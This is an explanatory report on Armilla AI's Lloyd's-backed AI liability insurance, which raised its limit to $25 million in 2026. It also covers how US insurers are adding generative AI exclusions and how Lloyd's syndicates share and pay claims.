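# Armilla's $25 million Lloyd's-backed AI liability insurance

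## What Armilla announced in January 2026

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that sells insurance against the failures of artificial intelligence systems. It chooses its customers and sets their prices, but underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, fund the claims. On 21 January 2026 Armilla AI (2026) announced that its AI liability policy would offer limits of up to $25 million per organisation. Liability insurance pays when others claim compensation from the policyholder, and the limit is the most the insurers will pay.

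Armilla also widened the policy. It strengthened the cover for generative AI, which produces text or images on request, and for AI agents, which also take actions such as placing orders. It added harms that general business policies normally cover, including damage to other people's property. Armilla said it made the changes because traditional insurers were excluding or restricting AI risks in their own policies. It has an interest in saying so because it sells the replacement cover, but others report the same trend. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, named AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the insurers that had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found that exclusions were still spreading in November.

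Armilla did not give the old limit in its announcement. *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2025), an article for the Canadian news site The Logic, put it at up to US$15 million shortly after the policy went on sale. If the two figures measure the same thing, the ceiling rose by two-thirds in about nine months. Both figures are maximums, and each customer's contract states its actual limit.

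### The fundraising that did not happen

The $25 million refers to Armilla's insurance coverage, but some readers thought investors had put that sum into the company. The trade site FF News ran Armilla's announcement under the company's own headline, *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026), which is accurate. FinTech Global cited FF News in *Armilla AI raises $25m to expand AI liability coverage* (2026), but reported that Armilla had "raised $25m" and would spend it on distributing the policy. FinTech Global then listed the sum among January's funding rounds in *InsurTech funding reaches $420m in January as US firms secure mega deals*.

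FinTech Global named no investor, and the rest of its article repeats the list of covers from Armilla's announcement. *About Armilla*, the company history on Armilla's website, also suggests that the $25 million was not new investment. In late November 2026 it still listed six investors, all of whom had taken part in the company's 2024 funding round. The $25 million is the most that insurers might have to pay on behalf of one policyholder. Armilla does not hold this money, and the insurers may never pay out any of it.

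### A chatbot and a refund

Armilla illustrates its cover with an example on its product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. A retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not offer, and customers bring a class action demanding the refunds that the chatbot promised.

The retailer is the policyholder and has paid the insurers a premium, the price of the cover. Insurers call the claimants, here the customers, third parties because they are outside the contract between the retailer and its insurers. The cover is therefore third-party liability insurance. It covers the customers' claim and usually the cost of defending it, but not the retailer's lost sales while the chatbot is offline.

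Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer settles for $2 million after spending $500,000 on lawyers. Its policy has a $5 million limit and a $100,000 deductible, which is the part of the loss the policyholder bears before the insurers pay anything. The retailer pays $100,000 and the insurers pay the remaining $2.4 million. If the settlement were $8 million and the legal bill were the same, the insurers would pay the $5 million limit and the retailer would pay the other $3.5 million. In Armilla's version of the case, defence costs count towards the limit, so each dollar spent on lawyers reduces the amount left for the settlement.

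The $5 million in this example comes from Armilla's stated cap of up to US$5 million per model, within a total of US$25 million, so a retailer with one faulty chatbot should not expect to claim the full total.

Premiums are small compared with coverage limits, and insurers depend on most policyholders never making a large claim. Hemmadi cited a Deloitte estimate that AI insurance premiums would total about US$80 million in 2025. Four full payouts of $25 million each would exceed that total.

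Something close to the retailer's case has already happened. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a Vancouver man that he could apply for a bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline refused to honour this, and in February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered it to pay him C$812.02. Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered the airline's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, so a mistake alone would not have been enough. The company republished the newspaper's article as *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). The award was also far smaller than the deductible in the example above, so a company with that deductible would have paid the passenger itself.

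The insurance is useful when the same wrong answer reaches many people. "With an AI system, one error can cascade," Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told Hemmadi. A team of human agents is unlikely to keep making the same mistake, but a chatbot can repeat it to dozens of shoppers before anyone notices.

A retailer might reasonably ask whether it already has cover for this. Most of the argument over AI insurance concerns three older kinds of policy:

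- Commercial general liability (CGL) is the standard US business policy. It covers injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. A refund that never arrives does not fit comfortably under any of these.
- Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that a professional or technology service caused a client financial loss. This is closer, but it suits a firm that sells services better than one that sells shoes. In *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* (2025), Armilla argued that many large companies have no general E&O cover at all.
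- Cyber insurance covers events such as data breaches and ransomware attacks. Nobody broke into the retailer's chatbot.

Existing policies are a poor fit for AI risks, but they may cover some of them. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology E&O policies could cover liability for software errors, and cyber policies could cover a data breach that involves an AI system. Ramakrishnan acknowledged to Hemmadi that many businesses already have partial cover under their existing policies. The amounts may be the bigger problem. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that a general policy with a $5 million limit might allow only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Lockton sells Armilla's products, so Gill is not a neutral source, but $25,000 would cover little of the cost of a class action.

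### From testing models to insuring them

Armilla started in Toronto in 2020. It says it spent its first years testing AI systems for accuracy, robustness and fairness, and that it has completed more than 500 evaluations. BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* reports that Armilla raised a first round of funding in 2021 from investors including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and used it to pay engineers to build its testing tool.

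Armilla moved into insurance in 2023, when it joined Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme in which new firms develop products with help from people in the Lloyd's market. Lloyd's says in its company profile, *Armilla AI*, that Armilla designed two products during the programme, a warranty for AI products and a liability policy.

Armilla introduced the warranty first, in September 2023, in *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed™* (2023), with backing from the reinsurers Swiss Re and Greenlight Re and the insurer Chaucer. If an AI product fell short of its agreed performance measures, the buyer got back the licence fee. The retailer with the chatbot would therefore recover what it had paid the software vendor but still face its customers in court. Ramakrishnan told BetaKit in 2024 that the warranty would have covered Air Canada's error, which seems inconsistent with a product that refunded the licence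 fee but did not compensate the passenger.

In February 2024 Armilla announced a seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, led by Mistral Venture Partners. Sources disagree on its size. The law firm Torys reported C$4.5 million (*Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*), while BetaKit reported C$6 million, or US$4.5 million, and added that the round had closed the previous December. The discrepancy probably arose because Armilla AI (2024) announced "$4.5M" without naming a currency.

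Reports differ on how much Armilla has raised. BetaKit put its total funding at the time at US$7 million, but eight months later Ramakrishnan gave a figure of about US$5.5 million in *Armilla AI hires TD executive as it chases insurance business* (Hemmadi, 2024). Even the higher total is less than a third of the $25 million that Armilla now offers on a single policy. A company of this size could not credibly promise that much from its own funds, so the identity of the insurers behind the policy matters a good deal to buyers.

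In 2024 Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that Lloyd's underwriters authorise to issue policies on their behalf. Chaucer sponsored the application. Armilla describes itself as the first coverholder to deal only in AI liability, and Lloyd's repeats the description in its profile. In October 2024 the business still consisted of assessments and warranties. It had 12 staff, and Ramakrishnan declined to disclose its revenue.

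The liability policy followed in April 2025. Chaucer (2025) presented it as an extension of the warranty in response to demand for broader protection. In *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, a sales page for AI vendors, Armilla calls it the first affirmative AI liability policy. "Affirmative" means the contract names AI failures as insured, so the customer does not have to argue that an older policy covers them by implication. The claim depends on that narrow wording, because the German reinsurer Munich Re had been selling AI cover for years. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates its first AI policy, for an anti-fraud model, to 2018.

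Armilla raised its limit to US$25 million in January 2026, nine months after the launch. In February, *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) announced a package that pairs Armilla's liability policy with Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O insurance. The package's terms mention AI liability limits of "$25 million or more" per organisation. Armilla does not seem to have raised its standard offer since January. In late November 2026, its website still listed US$25 million as the maximum, and the January increase was the most recent event in the company's published history.

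### Who buys the policy, and where

Armilla sells to vendors of AI products and to companies that use AI in their own operations. Vendors buy the policy partly as a sales tool, since a large customer may want proof of insurance before it signs a contract. Companies that use AI, whether they built the system or bought it, want to know who will pay when it fails. The retailer and the firm that supplied its chatbot might both want cover for the same incident, because courts have not yet settled whether the maker or the user of an AI system is responsible for its mistakes. Lauren Nickerson, a lawyer at Torys, told Hemmadi that the answer would depend on the circumstances of each case.

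Armilla cites an October 2025 Geneva Association survey as evidence of demand. In it, 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers signalled a need for dedicated generative AI cover, but the figure does not show how many would pay the premium. Armilla did not say how many policies it had sold when it announced the higher limit. It said that it served companies from young AI firms up to the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue. Reuters' *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025) had given its stated target as small businesses up to the larger end of the mid-market.

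None of the customers named on Armilla's product page mentions having bought the liability policy. Private AI, which makes software for removing personal details from documents, praises the warranty. The lender-technology firm MKIII also appears as a warranty customer, and the telecommunications company TELUS describes an evaluation of its support tool. These endorsements should not count as evidence that the liability policy is selling well. The lack of any mention of it is only weak evidence of low sales, because some buyers may prefer not to advertise that they are insured against lawsuits.

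Armilla's preferred sectors include financial services, hiring, telecommunications, retail and professional services. Healthcare was on the list in January 2026 but was missing from the product page by November. Armilla has not announced that it stopped insuring healthcare companies.

At launch, Chaucer offered the policy only to US businesses, but its worldwide territorial limits allowed for claims that arose abroad. This is why a policy for North American buyers can include defence costs under the European Union's AI Act. An Armilla representative told Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* column (2025) that sales would begin in North America, with plans to launch in the UK and the European Union. Nineteen months after the policy went on sale, Armilla's website still listed brokers only in the United States and Canada.

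## How ordinary business insurance came to exclude AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. If a retailer's chatbot caused harm that the policy would have covered had a shop assistant caused it, the insurer had no AI clause to cite in refusing the claim. Insurance lawyers call this unplanned cover "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes insurers absorbing AI losses through general liability, professional and cyber policies because nothing in the wording excluded them. Insurers had not priced the risk, and customers could not be sure of being paid, because an insurer could still dispute a loss it had not anticipated.

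### The precedent of silent cyber

The name comes from "silent cyber", an earlier term for cyber risk that insurers had taken on without meaning to. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled computers at companies around the world. Some victims claimed on property policies written with fires and floods in mind, and the attack exposed how much cyber risk insurers had unintentionally covered.

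In 2019 Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to state explicitly whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses. Leung and colleagues give 2020 as the deadline for property business. According to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, the change took several years to spread through property, marine, casualty and financial insurance. A separate market for cyber policies grew alongside the exclusions.

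AI is following the same course more quickly, but it is harder to separate from everything else a company does. A cyberattack usually involves somebody getting into a computer system. Leung and colleagues note that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed, or only part of the background, and each of these can point to a different policy. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* adds that the risk reaches companies that do not think of themselves as AI businesses, through employees' own chatbots and the features that vendors build into ordinary software. A retailer could probably list the data breaches it discovered last year, but not every email its staff wrote with a chatbot's help.

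Customers who lost cyber cover under their general policies could buy a cyber policy instead. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no equivalent for AI among "admitted" products, which are sold by state-licensed insurers. Specialist AI policies exist, but Leung and colleagues note that several are surplus-lines products. These are sold outside the admitted market, which affects the buyer's protection if the insurer becomes insolvent.

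The incentives differ too. Lloyd's forced its insurers to choose, whereas American insurers can still write policies that don't mention AI. Leung and colleagues suggest that state regulators borrow from the Lloyd's bulletins and require clearer disclosure. Insurance Insider reported in June 2026 that prices were softening in casualty insurance, the branch that includes liability. In such a market, an insurer that adds an unpopular exclusion may lose customers to one that does not.

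### Three optional endorsements

The standard American exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO drafts the wording that most US insurers use to build their CGL policies. In July 2025 it published the exclusions as endorsements, documents that change a policy's terms, for use from January 2026. An insurer can attach one to every policy, only to the policies of a few customers it considers risky, or to none.

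A standard CGL policy has two main liability parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for personal and advertising injury. The three endorsements remove different pieces of this cover when the harm arises out of generative AI:

| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Bodily injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Removed | Removed |
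| CG 40 48 | CGL | Unchanged | Removed |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations cover | Removed | Not part of this cover |

Products and completed operations insurance covers harm that a company's goods cause after it sells them, or that its work causes after it finishes the job. A roofer relies on it when a roof leaks a year later.

ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, fits on one page, most of it headings. It defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and can "create content or responses", including but not limited to text, images, audio, video and code. ISO used the same definition in CG 35 08. Verisk based it on existing definitions from government sources and the association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article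 from Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents.

A customer-service chatbot plainly fits this definition, but other systems are less clear. Lyons illustrates insurers' fears with a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which passes a whole run of defective goods and turns one error into thousands of identical claims. Because that system sorts products and does not write or draw anything, a manufacturer would have a good argument that the exclusion does not apply, although an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response.

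### How far "arising out of" reaches

The other difficult phrase is "arising out of". A builder might ask a chatbot how many posts a wooden deck needs and do the rest of the job from experience. If the deck collapses and an injured guest sues, Coverage A would normally apply. With CG 40 47 attached, coverage may depend on why the deck fell.

If the chatbot recommended too few posts, the injury arose out of generative AI on almost any reading, even though the chatbot worked for only a few seconds on a job that took weeks. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, similarly told Rosanes that the exclusion could apply to a contractor who used AI for only one estimate, if that estimate contributed to a later claim.

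Now suppose the number of posts was right, but a worker left the bolts loose. The builder used AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the collapse. An insurer might still cite the chatbot to deny the claim, but the builder would have a strong reply. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that US courts interpret exclusions narrowly and have refused to apply such phrases to remote connections. They have also ruled in favor of coverage where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct.

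The guest's lawyers may allege both faults because they do not yet know which one mattered. The insurer may then have to defend the whole lawsuit, since the duty to defend generally applies if any part of the claim might be covered. Having the insurer pay for that defense could be worth a great deal to a small builder, even if the insurer later refuses to pay part of the settlement.

Policyholder Pulse also argues that if nearly every business task involves some AI, a literal reading of the exclusion would leave customers paying for a policy that covers almost nothing, and courts have refused to let exclusions "swallow" the cover in this way. It suggests looking at older policies too, because many CGL policies cover injuries that happened during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later. A 2023 policy without an AI exclusion may therefore still pay, and an insurer that added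 the exclusion in 2026 might find it harder to argue that the 2023 wording already excluded AI.

These arguments favor policyholders and come from a law blog written for them, and insurers will have counterarguments. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, said there was still no leading case on how courts would interpret AI exclusions (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

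### Berkley's exclusion and the other filings

W. R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute". The exclusion, form PC 51380, is for E&O, directors and officers (D&O), and fiduciary policies. D&O policies cover claims against a company's leaders, and fiduciary policies cover those who manage employee benefit plans.

The exclusion applies to AI in general. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* reproduces its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The vision system on the production line would count, as would a bank's fraud detector or an email spam filter. Policyholder Pulse notes that companies used such systems long before the recent boom in generative AI.

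Berkley also excludes more kinds of conduct. The clause applies to actual or alleged use of AI by "any person or entity", not just the policyholder. It also applies to statements about AI, breaches of AI laws and a company's own AI procedures, and to a policyholder's failure to spot content that somebody else produced with AI. An accountant who accepts a fraudster's AI-generated invoice, for example, could lose cover for the resulting claim.

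Other insurers have taken positions between ISO's and Berkley's. Hamilton Insurance Group has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, which it defines with examples including ChatGPT and Midjourney. AIG, Great American and Berkley, which all went to regulators, warned that chatbots and AI agents could expose them to billions of dollars in claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that related claims would probably increase.

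Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that exclusions give underwriters enough stability to accept a customer they might otherwise turn away. Verisk has an interest in defending its own forms, but the argument is reasonable, because a manufacturer may prefer a general policy without AI cover to no general policy.

### Forms available, filed and in use

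ISO has made its AI exclusions available to every insurer that uses its forms, and many insurers have filed them with state regulators. There is much less evidence on how many customers now have one in their policy. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between exclusions that are available, those that have been filed, and those that are in customers' policies.

Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia, with 2,369 already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Rosanes reported the count in August, and it reappeared in September under a stronger headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The count does not establish that claim, though it may be true. A record in force means that an insurer may use the form in that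 state. One insurer that files in 40 states can create 40 records without attaching the exclusion to a single policy, and the records also include umbrella, package and E&O insurance.

Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains why insurers file forms they may not use. Approval takes time and differs by state, so an insurer may want a form ready in case losses rise, and may then apply it only to high-risk customers. The article reports an analysis by Insuraviews, which tracks such filings, covering 1 January to 21 April 2026. A few big companies filing in many states explain much of the volume. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%.

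About 40% of these exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer has used up its main policy. Suppose a retailer has a $1 million CGL policy with no AI exclusion and a $10 million umbrella policy with one. The retailer may believe it has $11 million of coverage if its chatbot injures someone, but only the first $1 million would be available.

Regulators have rarely rejected insurers' requests to exclude AI, though the published approval rates differ. Insuraviews found that states had approved just over 41% of the filings and rejected less than 1%. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report by The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests. Undecided applications may explain the gap, since more than half the filings Insuraviews counted had been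 neither approved nor rejected. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Regulators' objections included missing definitions, overly broad language and conflicts with new state AI laws.

Nobody has shown that insurers are widely using their permissions to exclude AI. If they were, CSIS would be right to argue that insurance is now regulating American AI "by withdrawal". Lam said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the ISO exclusions. McMullin expected rapid adoption, but thought its extent might not become clear until customers renewed their policies. She also expected some insurers to hold back for fear of losing business, or to keep covering AI risk at a higher price.

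Later reports do not settle the matter. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard. In November, Lucas warned brokers that most of their clients had not checked their cover. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, told Big "I" that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, an early forecast that looks too high. Testudo sells a policy to replace the cover that the exclusions remove.

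Counting exclusions can also understate the change. Fenwick reports that some insurers are narrowing definitions or revising their basic policy forms instead of adding a clause with "AI" in the title. Others rely on existing limits. Customers may discover these restrictions only when they file a claim. Surplus-lines insurers, some of which were quick to introduce AI exclusions, generally do not need state approval for their wording, so counts of state filings miss many of their exclusions.

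### The loss that general liability never covered

The ISO exclusions make little difference to the retailer whose chatbot promised refunds. Its customers lost only money, and CGL insurance generally does not cover a customer's purely financial loss, even without an exclusion like CG 40 47.

The result would differ if the chatbot told a shopper to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured him. He could claim for bodily injury, and CG 40 47 could remove cover that the retailer once had under Coverage A. If the chatbot falsely told other people that the shopper was a thief, he could claim for defamation, and either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove the cover under Coverage B.

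This makes Armilla's policy only a partial replacement for the cover that the ISO forms remove. It mainly covers claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected, and many of those will be for financial loss alone. The clearest overlap is in the cover Armilla added in January 2026 for harms such as damage to other people's property. Testudo's policy has a similar mixture, which according to Big "I" includes financial loss from AI errors, bodily injury, property damage and defamation. A company that buys either policy because of CG 40 47 gets back some of the cover it lost, along with a good deal that its CGL policy never provided.

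The E&O exclusions correspond more closely to what Armilla covers. A software firm might have expected its E&O policy to pay when its product gave a client wrong figures. If the policy renews with Berkley's exclusion, the firm loses cover for the kind of financial claim that Armilla's policy mainly covers. Fenwick finds that some insurers are declining to cover AI-generated outputs under technology E&O policies, and Leung and colleagues identify new AI exclusions in policies for architects, engineers and other design professionals. A retailer with no E&O policy loses nothing from these changes because it already lacked this cover.

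The lawsuits so far also suggest that AI disputes will mainly involve policies other than general liability. McMullin said most AI litigation had concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Some of these disputes might involve Coverage B, but McMullin expects the first big fights over AI exclusions to concern E&O and D&O policies.

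### Mapping what insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues tried to survey the whole market by comparing each of 55 AI threats, including hallucination, biased decisions and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 were products that offered some AI cover, six were older types of policy such as cyber and technology E&O, and six were current or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded every combination, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and trade reporting. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained.

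This produced 1,430 combinations. The coders found affirmative cover in 243, silent or unclear cover in 127 and an exclusion in 91. In the remaining 969, the product was irrelevant to the threat or the public evidence was too thin for them to assign a position. Armilla's liability policy affirmatively covered 30 of the 55 threats. AIUC, another specialist AI insurer, covered 44, and Testudo covered 22.

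Leung and colleagues warn against reading these as predictions of what an insurer would pay. They coded hallucination as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might contain conditions that rule out most claims, so they call their count of affirmative cover an upper bound. The threats also overlap. Two kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into an AI system, count separately even though they nearly always occur together. Armilla's 30 is therefore best read as a measure of how broadly it describes its policy.

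The overall totals also depend on what the list includes. More than half the entries are products that advertise AI cover, and each counts equally regardless of sales. The six older types of policy on the list do not include CGL insurance. The coders read the ISO exclusions narrowly and marked them as excluding only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's PC 51380, but said a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. The finding that affirmative positions outnumber exclusions is therefore weak evidence about the cover an ordinary business has.

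In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared their map with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the change in a system's performance as conditions change, but the incident records contained no cases of it. Only three products affirmatively covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The comparison suggests that the number of products covering a threat is a poor guide to how often that threat causes harm. It does not prove that drift cover is useless, since drift may be less visible to the public than fraud.

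### Mainstream insurers adding AI cover

While some insurers were filing exclusions, others were adding AI cover. HSB, a Munich Re company, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. On 17 September, the Lloyd's insurer Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology E&O policies included affirmative AI cover. Insurance Journal reported this along with an announcement by CFC, another specialist insurer, that it had added AI cover to its policies for financial institutions. On 25 September, Insurance Journal reported that Beazley had since announced further cyber endorsements for risks from businesses' own use of AI.

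Some insurers exclude AI risk from some policies and cover it in others. AXA was one of the two largest filers of generative AI exclusions in early 2026, yet its commercial insurance division, Axa XL, had added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber cover in October 2024. Chubb had filed to exclude generative AI by April 2026. In October its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said the industry had to "put arms around" AI liability and could approach it as it had earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). An insurer may want to keep AI risk out of a general policy priced without AI in mind, but still be willing to sell cover for it where it can set a price and a limit.

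Armilla's account of traditional insurers retreating from AI is therefore incomplete. A software vendor may now find the cover it needs in a technology E&O policy from an established insurer. The retailer is less likely to, because cyber policies mainly cover attacks and data breaches. Fenwick also cautions that adding an endorsement that lists specific AI failures may narrow a policy that might otherwise have covered other AI failures because it didn't mention AI.

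## Who pays when a Lloyd's-backed policy is claimed on

Armilla's customers deal with Armilla, but several insurers at Lloyd's, not Lloyd's itself, pay for their losses. A small business that buys AI cover from HSB can seek payment from one insurance group.

The members of Lloyd's are legally the insurers, according to *Insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London*, part of the internal manual of HMRC, the British tax authority. Members are individuals, companies or partnerships that supply the capital, and each does business on its own account, according to MacKenzie's *The Lloyd's Litigation*. They group together in syndicates. Each syndicate has a managing agent, a firm that employs the underwriters and decides what to insure. The Lloyd's Corporation regulates the market, maintains its international licences and looks after the brand, but it is "not itself an insurer", according to the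 Lloyd's *Coverholder Welcome Pack* (2021).

"Lloyd's-backed" means that some members of the Lloyd's market have agreed to carry the risk. A buyer needs to know which members they are and how much of the risk each one carries.

### From the broker to the binder

The retailer with the chatbot would start with a broker, because Armilla offers its policy only through licensed surplus-lines brokers. The broker sends the retailer's details to Armilla, which assesses the chatbot and quotes a price. If the retailer accepts, Armilla issues the policy. The premium normally goes to the underwriters through the same channel, minus commissions for the broker and the coverholder.

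Armilla can issue the policy because it has a binding authority, or binder. Under this kind of contract, as Lloyd's explains in *Binding Authority Wordings*, a managing agent lets a coverholder make insurance contracts on behalf of the members of the agent's syndicate. The binder is an agreement between Armilla and the underwriters, not an insurance policy, and the retailer will probably never see it. The retailer's own contract is the policy, and it is the underwriters who owe the retailer money under it.

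Armilla needed more than Chaucer's sponsorship to become a coverholder. The Lloyd's *Coverholders* page lists two sponsors, a managing agent and a Lloyd's broker, and applicants must also supply business plans and financial information.

Lloyd's *Wording expectations for contracts of delegation*, updated in September 2026, also requires a binder to include terms on the scope of the coverholder's authority, the places where it may sell, the policy wording, the limits of liability and the total premium it may take in. If a binder capped premiums at $10 million and the average customer paid $100,000, the coverholder could sell about 100 policies before it had to stop or ask for a higher cap. Armilla has not published its premium cap. A coverholder can hold more than one binder, and it is unclear whether the $25 million limit comes from one or several.

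### Chaucer, AXIS and Convex

Chaucer led the binder when the policy went on sale in April 2025, according to Insurance Journal. Chaucer is a specialist insurer and a subsidiary of China Re, a Chinese reinsurance group. The leader is the central contact for the other insurers, known as followers, and must make sure they receive enough information to do their own jobs. Lloyd's does not let followers give the leader unlimited power to change the contract on their behalf.

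Armilla names two other Lloyd's underwriters behind the policy, AXIS Capital and Convex. It introduces the three names with "including", so there may be more. Armilla's page for brokers, *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI*, also names Greenlight Re. But that page advertises Armilla's warranty too, which Greenlight Re has backed since 2023, so it is weak evidence that Greenlight Re has a share of the liability policy.

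Armilla named only Chaucer when it launched the policy. It may have added insurers to raise the limit from $15 million to $25 million, but in its January announcement it credited only "A-rated global insurers" and did not explain where the extra capacity came from.

Neither Armilla nor the insurers appear to have published how they divide the $25 million. The division matters because Lloyd's members have several liability, meaning each is responsible only for its own share. Under the Lloyd's Act 1982, which MacKenzie quotes, each member underwrites "for his own part and not one for another".

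In the earlier example, the insurers owed the retailer $2.4 million. If three syndicates had taken 50%, 30% and 20% of the policy, they would owe $1.2 million, $720,000 and $480,000 respectively. If the third could not pay, the other two would not owe the retailer the missing $480,000. Within each syndicate, each member is likewise liable only for its own share.

The retailer should be able to identify the leader from its policy. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), the managing agents' trade body, drafted wording for US policies to meet Lloyd's rules. This wording lists the insurers as "Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's led by" a numbered syndicate. It does not name the followers, so a buyer who wants the full list and each insurer's share would have to ask the broker.

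A buyer should also ask whether Lloyd's underwriters cover every share of the risk, because Lloyd's allows a single binder to combine them with outside insurance companies. Armilla describes the policy as underwritten by "certain underwriters at Lloyd's", which suggests that no outside company is involved. Large insurance groups often own both Lloyd's underwriters and outside companies, so a group name such as AXIS or Convex on a web page does not show which legal entity has to pay.

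### How a claim travels back

When customers sue the retailer, it notifies the insurers, usually through its broker. The underwriters may decide for themselves whether the policy covers the lawsuit, or they may delegate that decision to the coverholder or another firm. Armilla does not seem to have said publicly which arrangement it has.

Syndicates that share a policy do not normally each investigate a claim. Under a Lloyd's Market Association model agreement (2023) for risks spread over more than one binder, a lead insurer handles the claim, and a second insurer joins it on complex cases. Claims outside the market's standard arrangements for lead insurers generally go to all the underwriters on the policy for a decision. Once they agree to pay, each pays its share.

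Suppose Armilla's binder did not allow it to insure online casinos, but it sold a policy to one by mistake. Under the same model agreement, the insurers handling the casino's claim would look only at the policy, not at whether Armilla had kept to its binder. They could take up the mistake with Armilla separately. This approach is sensible because the casino had no way to check the binder. However, insurers can choose whether to use the model agreement, and it is not clear that Armilla's backers have.

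Armilla is a small company, but if it failed, the underwriters would still owe the claims on policies already in force. Lloyd's *Oversight and Monitoring of Contracts of Delegation of underwriting authority* says that if a coverholder cannot manage its remaining business, the lead managing agent must work with the followers and the broker to transfer it to another competent firm. The retailer might face delays and unfamiliar claims staff, but it would not become a creditor of Armilla for its $2.4 million.

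### The chain of security

Lloyd's has three layers of assets, which it calls the chain of security, to cover the $480,000 that the syndicate could not pay. The amounts below are from Lloyd's *Capital structure*, as of 31 December 2025.

| Link | What it consists of | Amount | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Syndicates' assets, including premiums that managing agents hold in trust | £95.3 billion | Claims on the syndicate that holds the assets |
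| Second | Capital that members deposit at Lloyd's | £31.1 billion | The depositing member's own liabilities |
| Third | The Central Fund and other central assets | £3.2 billion in the Central Fund | Valid claims that a member cannot meet, at the discretion of the Council of Lloyd's |

The first amount provides less protection than it appears to. It supports every kind of insurance sold at Lloyd's, including cover for ships and hurricanes, and syndicates will need much of it for claims they already expect.

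The second link covers losses beyond those expectations. Each managing agent estimates how much capital its syndicate would need to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 outcomes, counting losses until it has paid every claim. Lloyd's reviews the estimate and adds 35%. A syndicate that needed £100 million would have to hold £135 million, and a member with a tenth of the syndicate would have to supply £13.5 million. The calculation's accuracy depends on estimating the worst outcomes, which is harder for AI than for a risk with decades of claims data.

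Only the third link allows the market's common funds to pay for one member's failure. Members pay into the Central Fund every year, and Lloyd's can levy special contributions, according to HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's*. Lloyd's also lists a "callable layer" of almost £3 billion, which it can demand from members. In the example, the Council could use central assets to pay the missing $480,000. It would have a strong commercial incentive, since the whole market depends on the promise that valid claims get paid, but the retailer has no automatic right to the money.

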